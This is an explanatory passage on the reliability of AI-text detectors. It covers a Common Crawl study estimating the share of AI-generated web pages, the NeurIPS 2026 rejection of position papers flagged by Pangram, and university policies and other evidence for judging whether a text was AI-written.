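*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, has the most careful correction for detector errors. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures cover old pages as well as new ones, but exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters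 of text and anything behind a login.

Visokay and colleagues mainly used Pangram's free model, which they could run on every page. They set its threshold for a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts, but on real web pages from the 30 snapshots before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These false flags clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of the 20,100 control pages, compared with 1,593 for the free model, so its results would have needed hardly any correction for false flags. But Pangram charges by the word for that model, so they used it only as a check.

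A single false positive rate (FPR) for the whole web would have been badly wrong for many kinds of pages, so the researchers grouped pages by language, length, domain ending (such as .com or .gov) and how central the site is in the network of links. For each detector, their model uses the pre-2022 pages to set an FPR for the language and adjust it for the other three features. If the free model flagged 35% of the pages in each of two groups and had a true positive rate (TPR) of 72.5% on both, the simple formula would give 45% AI text for a group with an FPR of 4.5% and 15% for one with an FPR of 28.5%. The full model estimates all the groups together, so that estimates for groups with few pages also draw on data from similar groups, and then weights each group by its number of pages in the archive.

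The correction for misses is cruder. Nobody knows which recent web pages are AI text, so the TPR has to come from benchmarks. These allowed only one value for English and one for all other languages. The free model caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts, after the researchers dropped a benchmark that resembled its training data. Keeping that benchmark would have raised the TPR to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share by about a fifth. For other languages the TPR was 36.3%, measured on texts by models from 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the validation sets covered. The estimate of 17.0% for non-English pages, compared with 32.8% for English-only ones, is therefore much less reliable than its interval suggests.

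The model also lets both error rates shift once after 2021. But a fall in the TPR looks the same in the data as a fall in the amount of AI text, so the researchers had to assume how large that shift could be. Their second detector, Binoculars, was meant to help, but on English and bilingual web pages its estimated TPR was almost equal to its FPR, which is where the formula breaks down. The 24% figure therefore depends almost entirely on one free detector and on assumptions about how often it misses text by new models. A rise this large is hard to explain by errors alone, but the real uncertainty is probably wider than 1.5 percentage points.

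Visokay and colleagues, who received free credits from Pangram, warn against using such flags on individuals. They write that a flag "supports a much narrower claim" than one about authorship. They cite the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its 2026 winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

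### Rejecting papers at NeurIPS

The correction gives only the number of false flags, so it can't show whether a particular document was wrongly flagged. An institution that wants to act on a flag needs a detector with a very low FPR on the kind of text it receives, and a rule for how much AI-written text is too much.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had such a rule for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and had to declare what they used. NeurIPS (2026) announced on June 2 that it had screened the submissions with Pangram 3.3.2. With the standard windows of 250 to 350 words, Pangram flagged every window in 28.2% of submissions. The chairs worried that a few AI sentences could get a long window flagged, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions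 with at least 90% of their windows flagged dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. Pangram also missed more AI text with the shorter windows, and only seven of ten position papers written by ChatGPT reached 90%.

The chairs then acted on 301 submissions:

| Share of windows flagged | Further condition | Submissions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, or another rejected submission | 79 | Rejected |
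| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance |

The 178 submissions in the first three rows, 18.4% of the total, normally had no right of appeal. The third condition is the weakest because authors who used no AI but were falsely flagged would declare no AI use, just as authors who used AI and lied would. The rule denied the falsely flagged authors an appeal, even though authors with higher scores who admitted using AI could still appeal.

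NeurIPS tested Pangram for false flags on 159 papers from a 2022 conference with similar writing. Pangram never flagged half or more of a paper's windows, which puts the rate of such errors below about 1.9%. However, this test used the standard windows, while the decisions relied on shorter ones. The chairs also had GPT-5.5 edit or write passages in 12 ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones, but the test used only ten source texts, so a detector that flagged a quarter of permitted edits could still pass.

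For the 123 submissions with a right of appeal, authors had until June 15 to supply a version history. They had to mark a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final one, and show that the AI had added no new substance. The announcement came before the deadline, so it doesn't include the results. The policy that authors had agreed to didn't mention version histories, and an honest author who hadn't kept one would have had to persuade the chairs with other evidence.

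### The case for screening and the case against

The NeurIPS chairs argue that submitting AI text shifts the work of checking it from authors to reviewers, and that so many submissions broke the rule that author declarations were not enough. They put the burden of proof on authors because they think the research community shouldn't have to do the work of making finer distinctions. Nakajima and Mizuno describe the same trade-off, in which a false flag burdens the author, who may have to contest a rejection, while a miss burdens reviewers and editors who assume that the text reflects its authors' work. *PNAS Nexus*, a journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, now lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions.

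Several universities instead stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimates that, at Turnitin's claimed FPR of 1%, about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022 could have been falsely flagged. Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than a day's notice and hadn't explained how it worked. Baylor University's *Turnitin AI Expiration* cites doubts about accuracy as a reason for letting the same feature lapse that December.

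Vanderbilt's estimate of false flags no longer holds for the best detectors. At the 0.032% false positive rate that Pangram measured on learners' essays, 75,000 papers would produce 24 false flags. The university's other objections hold up better. Students still can't inspect the reasons for a flag, and sending their work to an outside company raises privacy questions, which NeurIPS handled with an agreement that Pangram would keep no data. Screening also catches only some of the people who break the rules. Pangram 3.3.2, the version NeurIPS used, missed about a third of rewritten abstracts, so some authors who relied heavily on AI probably passed.

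The State University of New York at New Paltz still supports Turnitin's AI detector, and no other, although its *Faculty* page on the tool warns that no detector is perfectly accurate. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* tells instructors that Turnitin's tool provides "information, not an indictment" and cites Turnitin's own advice to take the predictions with a big grain of salt. The newspaper study that Emi and Spero co-wrote likewise calls Pangram "not infallible" and says its results do not prove who wrote an article.

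In other settings, there may be no rule on AI use to enforce. Russell and colleagues checked 200 newspapers that had published flagged articles and found that only 14 had a public policy on AI. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that editors still use imperfect detectors to weed out submissions and that some writers say they were falsely accused.

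### Does a second detector help?

If two detectors each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and their errors are independent, a teacher who acts only when both flag an essay gets a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 0.01%. The likelihood ratio rises from 90 to 8,100. If the second detector always makes the same mistakes as the first, it adds nothing. A teacher who keeps trying detectors until one flags the essay is more likely to accuse a student falsely. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors each had an FPR of 1%, but 11.9% of human abstracts were flagged by at least one of them.

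Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two agreed on 88.2%:

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The 108 articles in the bottom left, which only Pangram flagged, could be false flags by Pangram or misses by GPTZero. If they were all false flags, Pangram would be falsely labelling about 1.1% of all newspaper articles as AI, more than ten times its rate on the old opinion pieces. So most are probably misses by GPTZero, unless local news is much harder for Pangram than opinion pieces in national papers. A school that required both detectors to agree would discard about a fifth of Pangram's flags, most of them probably correct.

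Visokay and colleagues directly tested whether detectors make the same mistakes. On 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, the free Pangram model and Binoculars flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false flags were independent. But independence doesn't show that a detector is accurate, because one that flagged pages at random would also be independent of every other detector. Binoculars was little better than random on web pages.

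Two Pangram models, however, did not miss AI texts independently on RAID. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the free model missed, but only 4% of those the free model caught. Pangram 4's overall miss rate there was about 13%, so treating the two as independent would greatly overrate a second "human" verdict. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate for this reason. Their result doesn't settle whether the two models falsely flag the same people. Neither of Pangram 4's two false flags was among the free model's 1,593, but with only two, even independent detectors would rarely overlap.

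### Evidence that doesn't come from a detector

Other evidence adds most to a flag when it can't be wrong for the same reason as the detector. A teacher's feeling that an essay sounds like a chatbot is weak support, because the teacher and the detector may be reacting to the same phrases. A citation to a book that doesn't exist is stronger support, because it has little to do with the essay's style.

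The newspaper study gives a rough estimate of how strongly such an error suggests AI writing. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 100 it had labelled human for invented quotes, wrong statistics and similar mistakes. They found at least one in 41% of the articles labelled AI and 5% of those labelled human, a ratio of about 8. On its own, an error of this kind would raise a 10% probability that a text is AI-written to about 48%. The ratio comes from 2025 news articles and will be different for student essays, where people make more mistakes.

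Vanderbilt University suggests checking sources, comparing the text with the student's other work and talking to the student. A conversation can also help show who did the thinking, which no detector can determine. A student who can explain why the argument proceeds as it does has probably understood it, even if a model polished the sentences.

Drafts and version histories that show weeks of revision are strong evidence that the author wrote the text. A missing or short history is weaker evidence against the author, because many people write offline or in a single sitting. Someone determined to cheat can also create a false history by retyping a chatbot's answer bit by bit.

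Comparing an essay with a student's earlier work can also clear the student. If a detector flags essays that the student wrote by hand in class, it probably flagged the new essay because of the student's style.
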